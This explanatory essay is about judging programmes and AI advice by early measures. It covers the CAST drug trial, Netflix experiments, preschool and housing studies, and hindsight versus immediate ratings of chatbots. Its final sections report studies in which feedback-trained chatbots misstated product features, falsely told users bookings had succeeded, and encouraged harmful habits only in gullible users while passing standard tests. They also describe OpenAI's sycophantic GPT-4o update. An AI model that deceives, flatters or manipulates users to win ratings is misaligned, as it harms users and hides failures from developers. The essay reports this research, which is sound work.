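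The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. Doctors first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to a drug or a placebo. *Final Report CAST Study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The American College of Cardiology, in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), concluded that doctors should not use either drug for patients like these, even though the drugs may suppress the extra beats at first.

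Arrhythmia caused two-thirds of the deaths in the trial, and these were the deaths the drugs were meant to prevent. The drugs reduced the extra beats but could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Counting extra beats could not reveal this danger, so the count failed as a stand-in for deaths. A follow-on trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, because more patients on the drug were dying.

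The researchers discovered the mistake within two years because the deaths came quickly. A preschool programme with the same flaw would look like a success for three decades. Evidence of harm, like evidence of benefit, should be carried over only to comparable cases, but the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to apply the trial's result to many heart conditions it had not studied.

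### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Online companies run enough experiments to count how often surrogates mislead, which a single disaster cannot show. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms, each a version of the service that Netflix compared with the existing one. The late outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour averaged over 63 days, and the surrogate index predicted it from the first 14 days of the same measure.

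For each arm, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the index and the 63-day result led to the same conclusion: a significant gain, a significant loss or neither. They report agreement of about 95%, but always answering "neither" would have given 79% agreement, because that share of arms had no significant effect at 63 days. The 95% figure also looks slightly too high. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, compared with 79% for the 63-day results, so the two can have agreed on at most about 92.5% of arms.

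The results for launch decisions are more informative. If Netflix had launched every version with a significant gain on the index, 79% of those launches would also have had a significant gain at 63 days (the *precision*). The launches would have included 65% of all versions with a significant gain at 63 days (the *recall*). None of them would have been significantly harmful at 63 days.

Netflix may be able to accept missing a third of the good ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed ideas, and two-week experiments could allow up to four times as many. Netflix can also withdraw a bad feature. The ministry cannot run four times as many preschool trials, and children who attend a bad program cannot repeat those years.

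The test was also fairly easy. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two were bound to agree somewhat, and the full period was only 4.5 times as long as the early one. If the ministry used two years of early measures to predict earnings 31 years after the start, the full period would be more than 15 times as long as the early one.

### When early and late results differ in sign

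*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what other platforms have learned. It came out of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The typical problem it covers is using a seven-day experiment to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users over six months. Sigerson and colleagues note that a similar problem may arise when a developer adjusts a chatbot's model or standing instructions.

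Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also agreed that the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the metric a company cares about, is often hard to beat. However, they mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is easier than estimating the size of an effect. Effect sizes do change over time. When Pinterest added badges to its app, the gain in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could more than double between two months and a year.

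Sign changes were more common in a few areas, especially changes to the quality of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality filters to rank posts for a random group of users | More activity on most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more posts shown | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time than the comparison group after a year |
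| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
| Microsoft made Bing's search results less relevant on purpose | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In the first Facebook experiment, the filters against clickbait and against pages built to carry advertisements mattered most. People clicked on such material when they saw it, but over two years they used the site less. AI advice is probably more like these exceptions than like most changes to a website, because people can usually tell at once whether an answer is pleasant to read but may take years to find out whether it was good.

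It is also uncertain how rare sign changes are. The experts suspected that published studies exaggerate how common they are, because surprising results attract attention. But companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, and long experiments are expensive, so those that continue are not a fair sample. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

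The simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome, is unavailable for preschool because four-year-olds have no earnings. It can also fail when it is available. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers tried to raise revenue over 18 months by choosing which customers to target. Choosing them based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. By contrast, after the first month, the estimated effect on the surrogate index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue.

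The experts preferred to learn an index from past experiments where possible. To do this, a company calculates how much each past change moved the early and late measures, then fits a relationship across experiments. Random assignment keeps users' hidden characteristics from creating a false link, as they can in ordinary records. But if one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late measures will both be high even if the change did nothing. Companies can remove this error by splitting each experiment's users at random and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

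This requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few companies have enough. The experiments must also resemble the new one. One expert described a company that finds a link between use of its service at 7 days and at 60 days. The company could then raise 7-day use by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that would break the link. A developer who trains an adviser to raise an index similarly risks breaking the link between the index and the late result.

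### Hidden causes and the proximal method

Attendance can mislead even if the programme affects earnings only through attendance. Suppose family support, which nobody records, raises both attendance and later earnings. With everything measured from its average, attendance equals support plus luck, which vary equally and independently. Each point of attendance raises earnings by 0.1%, and each point of support raises them by a further 0.8%. On average, a child whose attendance is one point above the mean has support half a point above the mean. So each point of attendance predicts 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5% more earnings, as in the earlier example.

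A programme that raises attendance by 4 points without changing family support adds only 0.4% to earnings, but the index predicts 2%. The index can also get the sign wrong. If each point of attendance lowered earnings by 0.1% and each point of support raised them by 1.2%, the old data would still show a 0.5% gain per point of attendance. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same danger online, where a change could raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention.

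Measuring support reduces this bias, but a rough measure can leave much of it. Suppose a nurse rates each family's support before preschool starts, and the errors in the ratings vary as much as support itself does. In the example with a true effect of 0.1%, including these ratings in the model lowers the estimated effect of attendance from 0.5% to about 0.37% per point.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, solve this by using two imperfect measures of the hidden cause, family support. The first, W, is the nurse's rating, recorded in both data sets. It must be related to the programme and to attendance only through family support. The second, Z, is a teacher's rating, which only the old data need to contain. Once support and attendance are known, it must carry no further information about earnings. The errors in the two ratings must also be unrelated.

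The method first uses the old data to predict the nurse's rating from the teacher's rating and attendance. The prediction does not contain the nurse's random errors. The method then fits earnings to attendance and the predicted rating. With enough data, this recovers the true figures of 0.1% and 0.8%. The ministry can apply the resulting formula to the attendance and nurse's ratings of children in the new experiment. The lottery makes the ratings similar in both groups, so the difference in predicted earnings comes from attendance and is 4 × 0.1% = 0.4%.

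In general, the method looks for a function h that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

in the old data, and uses h in place of the ordinary index. W and Z must contain enough information about the hidden cause for this to work.

Hung and Chen tried the method on data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random into two samples, hiding late earnings in one and programme assignment in the other. They then used employment and earnings in the second and third years to estimate the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth.

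| Method | Estimated gain in weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of actual late earnings | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Ordinary surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Ordinary index with W and Z added as background facts | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal method | $16.43 | $7.92 |

Hung and Chen think the ordinary index was too low because trainees give up earnings while they train. In the old data, low early earnings are partly a sign of low ability, so they lower the index even for people who are investing in their skills.

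The proximal estimate is close to the right answer, but the evidence is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the ordinary index's estimate. The choice of proxies is also debatable. W was whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate, and Z was whether English was their mother tongue. The certificate might help someone get an early job, and fluent English might raise later pay. Either effect would violate the method's assumptions. Splitting one trial at random also guaranteed that the two halves were comparable, and a ministry using records from the 1990s would not have that guarantee.

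The proximal method does not account for treatment effects that bypass the early measures. Hung and Chen assume there are none, because no data set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. The method would therefore have missed the harm from the strict preschool rules and the heart drugs.

### Waiting for the late result

Researchers need late results to check each of these methods. The Netflix researchers had results from day 63, and Hung and Chen had earnings from the fourth year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate an index without running some long experiments.

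Checking how well an index predicts earnings in old data held back from training, the usual test of a machine-learning model, does not show how well it will estimate a programme's effect. Attendance can predict earnings very well because family support raises both, and still be a poor guide to what a programme will do. Bernard and colleagues examined nine trials, which tested programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy over 5 to 20 years. They did not find that an index which predicted late outcomes more accurately in the old data gave less biased estimates of a programme's effect.

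On average, the indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably partly because the early measures missed some of what the programmes did. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That may be sensible for programmes like those they studied, but making the same assumption about the heart drugs would have been disastrous.

Athey and colleagues recognise that people may doubt surrogacy in any single case, and propose a library of indices. For each late outcome, researchers would record the smallest set of early measures that had reproduced the known effects of several programmes. A ministry could then choose an index with a good record on similar programmes. Athey and colleagues' own contribution to the library comes from a job-training programme with nine years of results.

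For preschool and earnings at 35, every entry in the library would have to come from an experiment that enrolled four-year-olds at least 31 years ago and kept track of them. If an AI adviser recommended a kind of preschool that nobody had tried by the mid-1990s, the library could not show whether the index works for it.

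## Checking early measures against public programmes followed for decades

Researchers have followed a few public programmes long enough to compare early results with late ones. For each programme, the late results show whether an adviser would have been right to recommend whatever the early results favoured.

### Job training in California

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, 4,405 people got the programme and 1,040 did not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

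Athey and colleagues worked out how soon anyone could have known this. They set aside Riverside's later results and built a surrogate index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. They applied the index to Riverside's early results. For comparison, they tried simple extrapolation, which assumes the effect over all nine years equals the average effect to date.

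| Quarters of data | Extrapolation (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Extrapolating from the first six quarters gave an estimate that was far too high, because the programme's effect was large at first and then shrank. The index avoided this error because the other counties' records covered all nine years.

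An adviser using either method would have correctly said at every date that the programme helped. But whether the programme was worth its cost depends on the size of the effect. If California had considered it worth the cost only for a gain of more than 8 points, extrapolation would have supported the wrong decision from six months until about six years after the start, while the index would have supported the right one throughout.

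Still, the index needed six quarters of data to get close, and it takes the nine-year result to know that six were enough. Those six quarters also make up a sixth of the nine-year average, and this overlap helped the index here, as it did at Netflix. Riverside was also a favourable test because it was widely regarded as the GAIN site with the largest effect on earnings. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), which reanalyses the GAIN data, found that an index came closer to the true effect when it used 32 quarters instead of 16, and when it included earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment.

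Athey and colleagues could also test the index's assumptions, because the late results exist. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that the programme affected later employment except through the early measures. The comparability assumption failed, however: employment in Riverside over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same backgrounds and early records. This did not bias the estimate, because a shortfall that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. A shortfall that was larger for people with good early results would have biased it.

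Without the late results, nobody could have known which kind of shortfall to expect. If Athey and colleagues drop the surrogacy assumption but keep comparability, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gives a range of −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so neither shows whether the programme helped or harmed.

The ordinary index did much worse on Job Corps, where Hung and Chen found that it underestimated gains in both weeks worked and earnings. Riverside moved people straight into jobs, while Job Corps trained them first. An adviser that judges both programmes by early employment will therefore favour immediate jobs, even where training eventually raises earnings more. This bias may be avoidable, since Athey and colleagues report that a single index accurately predicted how long-term effects differed across the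 California sites, some of which emphasised training.

### Preschool and the fading of early gains

Hopes for preschool rest largely on two small randomised experiments in the United States. The Perry Preschool project began in Michigan in 1962 with 123 children, and the Abecedarian project in North Carolina in 1972 with 111 infants. According to *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022), both improved later school performance and, after high school, outcomes in employment, income, further education, crime and health.

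Most early measures would have led an adviser to recommend these programmes, but some would not have. Perry's effect on IQ had largely disappeared by about age eight. Abecedarian children were more aggressive than others in their first years at school, so an adviser that judged preschool by classroom behaviour would have rejected a programme with good adult results.

Tennessee's Voluntary Pre-K programme offers a free year of school to four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites with too many applicants offered places at random, and Durkin and colleagues followed 2,990 of the children. The parents of 1,076 of them also agreed to extra testing.

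| Approximate age | Children in the programme compared with the others | Recommendation on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5, end of preschool | Ahead, especially in literacy | Expand it |
| 6, end of kindergarten | Mostly level | No clear reason to fund it |
| 9, end of third grade | Behind in mathematics and science | Stop or redesign it |
| 12, end of sixth grade | Further behind, and behind in reading too, with more disciplinary problems | Stop or redesign it |

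An adviser that ranked state programmes by their early gains would have put Tennessee near the top. *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (Pion and Lipsey, 2022) found positive effects at kindergarten entry in a statewide sample of 155 classrooms and 5,189 children, and these compared well with the effects of more than a dozen other state programmes. Tennessee also met nine of the ten quality standards that the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER) promoted at the time. No other state has run an equally rigorous long trial, so it is unknown whether Tennessee's later reversal also happened elsewhere.

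The lower test scores are the most reliable negative finding, because they barely changed when the researchers estimated the missing data. In the same analysis, the differences in special education (11.7% of participants and 8.4% of the others in sixth grade) and in major disciplinary offences shrank and lost statistical significance. Preschool also gave schools an extra year to identify children for special education, so the higher rate may partly reflect earlier screening.

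Boston's results showed the reverse pattern. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) used the city's admissions lotteries and found no detectable effect on state test scores. But preschool increased high-school graduation, the number of students who took the SAT (a college admissions test) and college attendance, and it reduced juvenile incarceration. An adviser that waited for the test scores would have had no reason to recommend preschool, but would have been wrong not to if the aim was to get more children to college.

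Evidence on earnings from a large modern programme is very recent. *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?*, a July 2026 study of Texas, compares districts and age groups that gained access at different times. Where districts served three- and four-year-olds together, access raised earnings at 27 and high-school graduation by about 4% each, but did not affect college enrolment. Judging the Texas programme by college attendance, the measure that showed a benefit in Boston, would therefore have missed these gains.

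### Why scores fade while adult effects can appear

Test-score gains often fade because the other children catch up. Suppose children who attended preschool start kindergarten knowing 20 letters of the alphabet and the others know 10. By the end of the year, both groups know all 26, so the gap has closed, although nobody has forgotten anything. Education researchers call skills with a ceiling like this *constrained*. Vocabulary and mathematical reasoning have no ceiling and matter more later on, but they are harder to teach and test. Durkin and colleagues cite Drew Bailey and others, who argue that preschools should target skills that teaching can change, that later learning depends on, and that children would not otherwise acquire.

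Catching up can reduce a gain to zero but cannot turn it into a loss. Durkin and colleagues suggest that adults have to control a class of 20 four-year-olds so much that the children may not develop enough self-control. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

Preschool can affect adult lives without raising test scores if it changes something the tests do not measure. In Boston, that could plausibly be behaviour, because preschool also reduced disciplinary problems. Parag Pathak, who co-wrote the study, told MIT News that behavioural outcomes are relevant to whether someone goes to college. By this reasoning, the worse behaviour in Tennessee is a bad sign for those children's adult lives. But the early aggression among Abecedarian children was not followed by worse adult outcomes, so the evidence from Boston and Abecedarian conflicts.

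Long-term studies link self-control in childhood to better health and finances in people's thirties. Durkin and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a programme that *raises* self-control would bring the same benefits. The same doubt applied to school attendance.

### Do the old experiments still apply?

Perry and Abecedarian assigned children at random and followed them well into adulthood, and few later studies have done both. Both programmes worked intensively with highly disadvantaged African American children, who had few stimulating alternatives. Durkin and colleagues therefore question whether a less intensive statewide programme for a more varied population can produce similar results.

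In a randomised study, Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for poor children, improved literacy and language but not mathematics, and these gains disappeared by the end of kindergarten. An adviser relying on these results would have recommended Head Start at first and withdrawn the recommendation about a year later.

To measure Head Start's effects in adulthood, researchers have compared siblings. David Deming found in 2009 that children born between 1976 and 1986 did better as adults if they had attended Head Start, even though their advantage in test scores had faded. In 2020, Remy Pages and colleagues reported smaller effects after following the same sample for longer. For children who attended more recently, the effects were mostly negative. Those who had attended were less likely to be working or studying than siblings who had mostly received care at home.

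Sibling comparisons are weaker evidence than lotteries, because parents may have had a reason to send one child and not another. Even so, the change over time suggests that adult gains for one generation may not recur in the next. The old experiments show that preschool can improve adult lives, and the results from Boston and Texas suggest that large public programmes sometimes do. These findings don't show that a typical programme will, and the Tennessee results are a good reason not to assume so.

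### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US government enrolled 4,604 families from high-poverty housing projects in five cities in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. It chose at random which families to offer a housing voucher that they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods for the first year, which to offer an ordinary voucher, and which to offer none.

The vouchers improved adults' health and wellbeing but not their earnings. The final official evaluation, in 2011, found no effect on children's economic outcomes either. An adviser that counted only earnings would have advised against the vouchers, while one that also counted health could have recommended them from early on.

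*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) then used tax records up to 2012 and grouped the children by their age when the families were assigned. The table shows how being offered the restricted voucher affected yearly earnings.

| Children included | Earnings measured | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2008, at age 24 or over | −$237 | $757 |
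| Under 13 at assignment | 2008, at age 24 or over | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 at assignment | Ages 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |
| All | 2008–2012, at age 24 or over | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at assignment | 2008–2012, at age 24 or over | +$1,624 | $662 |

The estimate for younger children was already large in 2008, but it rested on only 552 observations and could easily have been chance. Four years later there were 8,420. The effect appeared only once people had finished their education and started work, so it did not show up in earnings between 16 and 21. For the families that used the voucher, the gain was $3,477 a year, or 31% of average earnings in the comparison group.

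Children who were 13 to 18 at assignment earned $967 a year less if their families were offered the voucher, although that difference could be chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest a simple model: each year in a better neighbourhood helps, but moving has a one-off cost because it disrupts friendships and schooling. The younger group averaged 8 years old and the older group 15, leaving about 10 and 3 years before age 18. If each year adds *b* to later yearly earnings and the move costs *d*, then

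10b − d = 1,624 and 3b − d = −967.

These equations give *b* ≈ $370 and *d* ≈ $2,077, so the benefit of an offer exceeds the disruption cost for children younger than about 12. This is only a rough illustration. Chetty and colleagues warn that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more years in a good neighbourhood from a disruption cost that rises with age.

Searching through enough subgroups will eventually turn up a large effect by chance. Chetty and colleagues examined age because their earlier study of more than five million families had found larger gains for children who moved younger. They also simulated 5,000 random reassignments of the vouchers and looked for equally strong results across five outcomes in any of 12 subgroups. Fewer than 1% produced them. By 2016, an adviser should have recommended the restricted voucher for families with young children, but not as a way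 to raise teenagers' or parents' earnings.

Neighbourhood poverty did fairly well as an early measure. Families that used the restricted voucher lived in neighbourhoods with poverty rates 22 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, while the difference for ordinary vouchers was 12 points. The younger children's estimated earnings gains were in nearly the same proportion, at $3,477 for the restricted voucher and $1,723 for the ordinary one, though the smaller estimate could be due to chance. The same fall in neighbourhood poverty had no detectable effect on adults' earnings, so the measure is useful only to someone who already knows that age matters.

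*Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (2026) found a similar divide between generations in HOPE VI, a federal programme that rebuilt run-down public housing. Adults living in the public housing saw no income gains, according to Opportunity Insights' (2026) account of the study. The paper found that the rebuilt neighbourhoods raised children's later earnings, largely through more contact between public-housing residents and people in the surrounding area.

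### Which early measures worked

| Early measure | Agreed with the later result | Missed or misjudged it |
|---|---|---|
| Index of employment, earnings and similar records | GAIN | Job Corps |
| Skills at the end of preschool | Perry, Abecedarian | Tennessee (test scores at 12) |
| School test scores | Perry, Abecedarian | Head Start (siblings), Boston |
| Behaviour at school | Boston | Abecedarian |
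| Parents' earnings, as a guide to children's | None | Moving to Opportunity, HOPE VI |
| Neighbourhood poverty | Moving to Opportunity, for younger children | Moving to Opportunity, for teenagers and adults |

The table draws on nine programmes, and no row covers more than four. Even a perfect record over four would be weak evidence that a measure is reliable, because a measure that is right only 47% of the time would still be right on all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that a measure is right at least 90% of the time would take 29 successes out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Both calculations assume that the programmes are independent and resemble the one an adviser must now judge.

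The row for skills at the end of preschool is the most worrying for the education ministry, because those results are the quickest to collect. An adviser rewarded for raising those skills would have favoured programmes like Tennessee's. Waiting until the children were nine would have exposed the problem in Tennessee but missed the benefits in Boston.

### Late results from a world that has changed

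Over thirty years, both a programme and what children would do without it can change. Suppose preschool raises adult earnings by 3% compared with care at home, and all preschools are equally good. If every child in the comparison group stays at home, the measured effect will be 3%. In Tennessee, about 34% of the comparison children whose parents the researchers interviewed attended another programme, so the measured effect would be about 2%. In a Boston lottery study by Christina Weiland and colleagues, only about 3% of the comparison group attended no preschool, so it would be about 0.1%. An old trial can therefore overstate what one more preschool would achieve today, even if preschool is as effective as it was then.

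Programmes change too. Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022) recounts that Tennessee passed a law in 2016 to raise preschool quality after the previous year's disappointing results. NIEER's *Tennessee has Focused on Quality Improvement* (2026) reports that only one-fifth of children have access. A legislator deciding now whether to expand the programme is considering a different version from the one in the trial.

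Long studies also run into unexpected events. The Tennessee children entered ninth and tenth grade in the pandemic year of 2020–21, and the researchers focused mostly on the pandemic's effects. That project ended in 2025, and the Institute of Education Sciences' summary of it, *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19*, does not report how preschool affected results in high school. When the children turn 35, around 2040, the version of the programme they attended will be 30 years old.

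Newer trials reflect current conditions better but have only early results. Creating Moves to Opportunity, a randomised trial in Seattle and the surrounding county, offered families counselling, contacts with landlords and short-term financial help. This raised the share renting in high-opportunity areas from 14% to 54%, according to lecture slides by Chetty. Miller and Verma (2026), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, have registered a follow-up of up to seven years that will measure housing, parents' employment and earnings, and children's school performance. Moving to Opportunity showed no significant effect on parents' earnings or adolescents' educational outcomes, even though the younger children later earned more. If the new follow-up also finds no effect on these outcomes, an adviser should not conclude that the moves did not help the children.

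## Collecting ratings of advice, at once or after the result

Even early measures such as test scores take a year or more. A rating takes seconds, and a developer can ask for one after every answer. But when an official rates advice on preschool at the end of a conversation, no child has yet gone to preschool because of it. The official can judge whether the answer was clear and dealt with the question, but can rate the quality of the advice only by how well they expect it to work, and much of that expectation comes from the adviser.

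Suppose two advisers both recommend preschool with home visits to an official. One says that it may raise earnings by about 3% and that early gains in test scores often fade. The other promises that it will transform the children's lives. The children would get the same programme either way, but the second adviser will probably get the higher rating. If V is the true outcome of following the advice, and m is the amount by which the conversation leads the official to overestimate it, the rating is roughly V + m. Training on these ratings raises the sum, and m is usually easier to raise than V because the adviser only has to change its wording.

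*Hindsight feedback* is a rating that a person gives after seeing a real or simulated result of the advice. It should remove most of m, since the person no longer has to guess the result.

### An experiment with hidden features

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared the two kinds of rating in a setting where the true outcome is easy to calculate. A customer wants, for example, the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the prices and eight features of three televisions. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask. After the conversation, the customer buys one television or none, and the purchase gets a utility score:

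- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid

In one case, televisions A and C both have 8K resolution, but A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't listed. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

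A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the training ratings. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. In the immediate scheme, it picked without knowing how the purchase had turned out. In the hindsight scheme, it first received a simulated result, such as whether the television met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurants and online courses. The table shows the shopping results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model.

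| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero. They were almost perfectly satisfied, but would have been better off buying nothing. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and course advice.

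Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person did one shopping task with one version, choosing questions from a menu and reading prepared answers. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and their choices determined the regret rate.

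| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots score almost the same in the first row, with the worse one slightly ahead. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would not learn that most of one chatbot's customers wanted to undo their decision.

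These differences are large and very unlikely to be chance, but the study with people covered only shopping, and the participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase. To check that the simulated customer's preferences matched real ones, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. This is encouraging, but it would still happen about 5% of the time if the majority agreed with the model in only 74% of such scenarios (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

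Hindsight ratings also failed to penalize one kind of misleading advice. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which A had at $950 and B at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot described A as the only suitable option. The customer bought A, and hindsight would confirm that it had adjustable racks. In the terms used for preschool, the customer saw the outcome but not the counterfactual, which was that B would have met the same need for $180 less. Liang and colleagues also tried *oracle hindsight*, which gives the rater full information on every option. That is possible with three dishwashers, but nobody has full information on how a student's life would have gone if the student had chosen differently.

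### Why a flawed simulator can still help

The chatbot's own model simulated results less accurately than the larger one, but training with it still turned a large loss into a small gain. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the source of the errors in each kind of rating. An immediate rating averages over the person's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot's words shape. A hindsight rating averages over results from a simulator that never receives the conversation, so a chatbot cannot improve its rating by describing a television more favourably.

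Suppose the simulator wrongly reports whether a purchase was suitable 20% of the time, and the rater gives +1 when the report says suitable and −1 when it says unsuitable. A suitable purchase then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an unsuitable one −0.6. Training still favours the honest recommendation, though with a weaker signal, and would do so at any error rate below 50% as long as errors are equally common for every item.

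That condition is hard to meet outside a shop. A simulator might predict that preschool built around test practice raises earnings by 4% and that home visits raise them by 3%, when the true figures are 1% and 3%. An adviser trained on its results would recommend test practice, and every rater who saw an honest description of those results would approve. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for misleading the rater, but it still rewards recommending whatever the simulator overrates. The simulator is another proxy and can fail in the same ways as a surrogate index.

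### From one step to thirty years

Whether a television has 8K resolution is fixed before the conversation starts, so simulating the result takes one step. The score for the experiment's course adviser had the same form, although that role may sound closer to a careers adviser's. It depended on the course's price and whether it had a required feature, such as a certificate. It did not include whether the student learned anything or found a job.

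To simulate a career, a model would have to predict whether the student finishes the degree, what employers want by then, whether there is a recession, and whether the student comes to like the work. If a simulator had a 95% chance of getting each year right after getting all the earlier years right, it would get all thirty years right about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). To simulate a school reform, it would also have to predict how thousands of teachers and families react to the reform and to each other. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the context as they unfold.

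Real hindsight avoids the simulator but takes time. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on what a rater misses by looking only N steps ahead. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and a result keeps a fraction γ of its value for each step of delay, the estimated difference between two advisers is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

The second factor is the largest possible difference, so γ^(N+1) is the share of that maximum that might still be to come. With yearly steps and the ministry's discount rate of 3.5%, γ is 1/1.035. A rating after two years could leave out up to 90% of the maximum, and a rating after ten years up to 68%. For a purchase that succeeds or fails on the first day, the missing share is close to zero.

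### Raters who are easy to win over

The chatbot in the shopping experiment misled customers in general, but a more capable adviser could mislead only those who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see, and they tended to give answers that mentioned the error a bad rating. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

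Another setting resembled therapy. Some simulated users were gullible and gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged their harmful habits, while others preferred sound advice. The model learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the harmful habits of the first group while advising the second properly. This happened even when only 2% of users were gullible. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find one in which the model encouraged a harmful habit.

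The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. Using a second model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the trained model's manipulation became subtler. The experiment shows that a developer cannot rely on sensible raters to outvote gullible ones, because the model can treat each group differently. It cannot show how often such manipulation would occur with real users, because the users were simulated and the researchers wrote their gullibility into the prompts.

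### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

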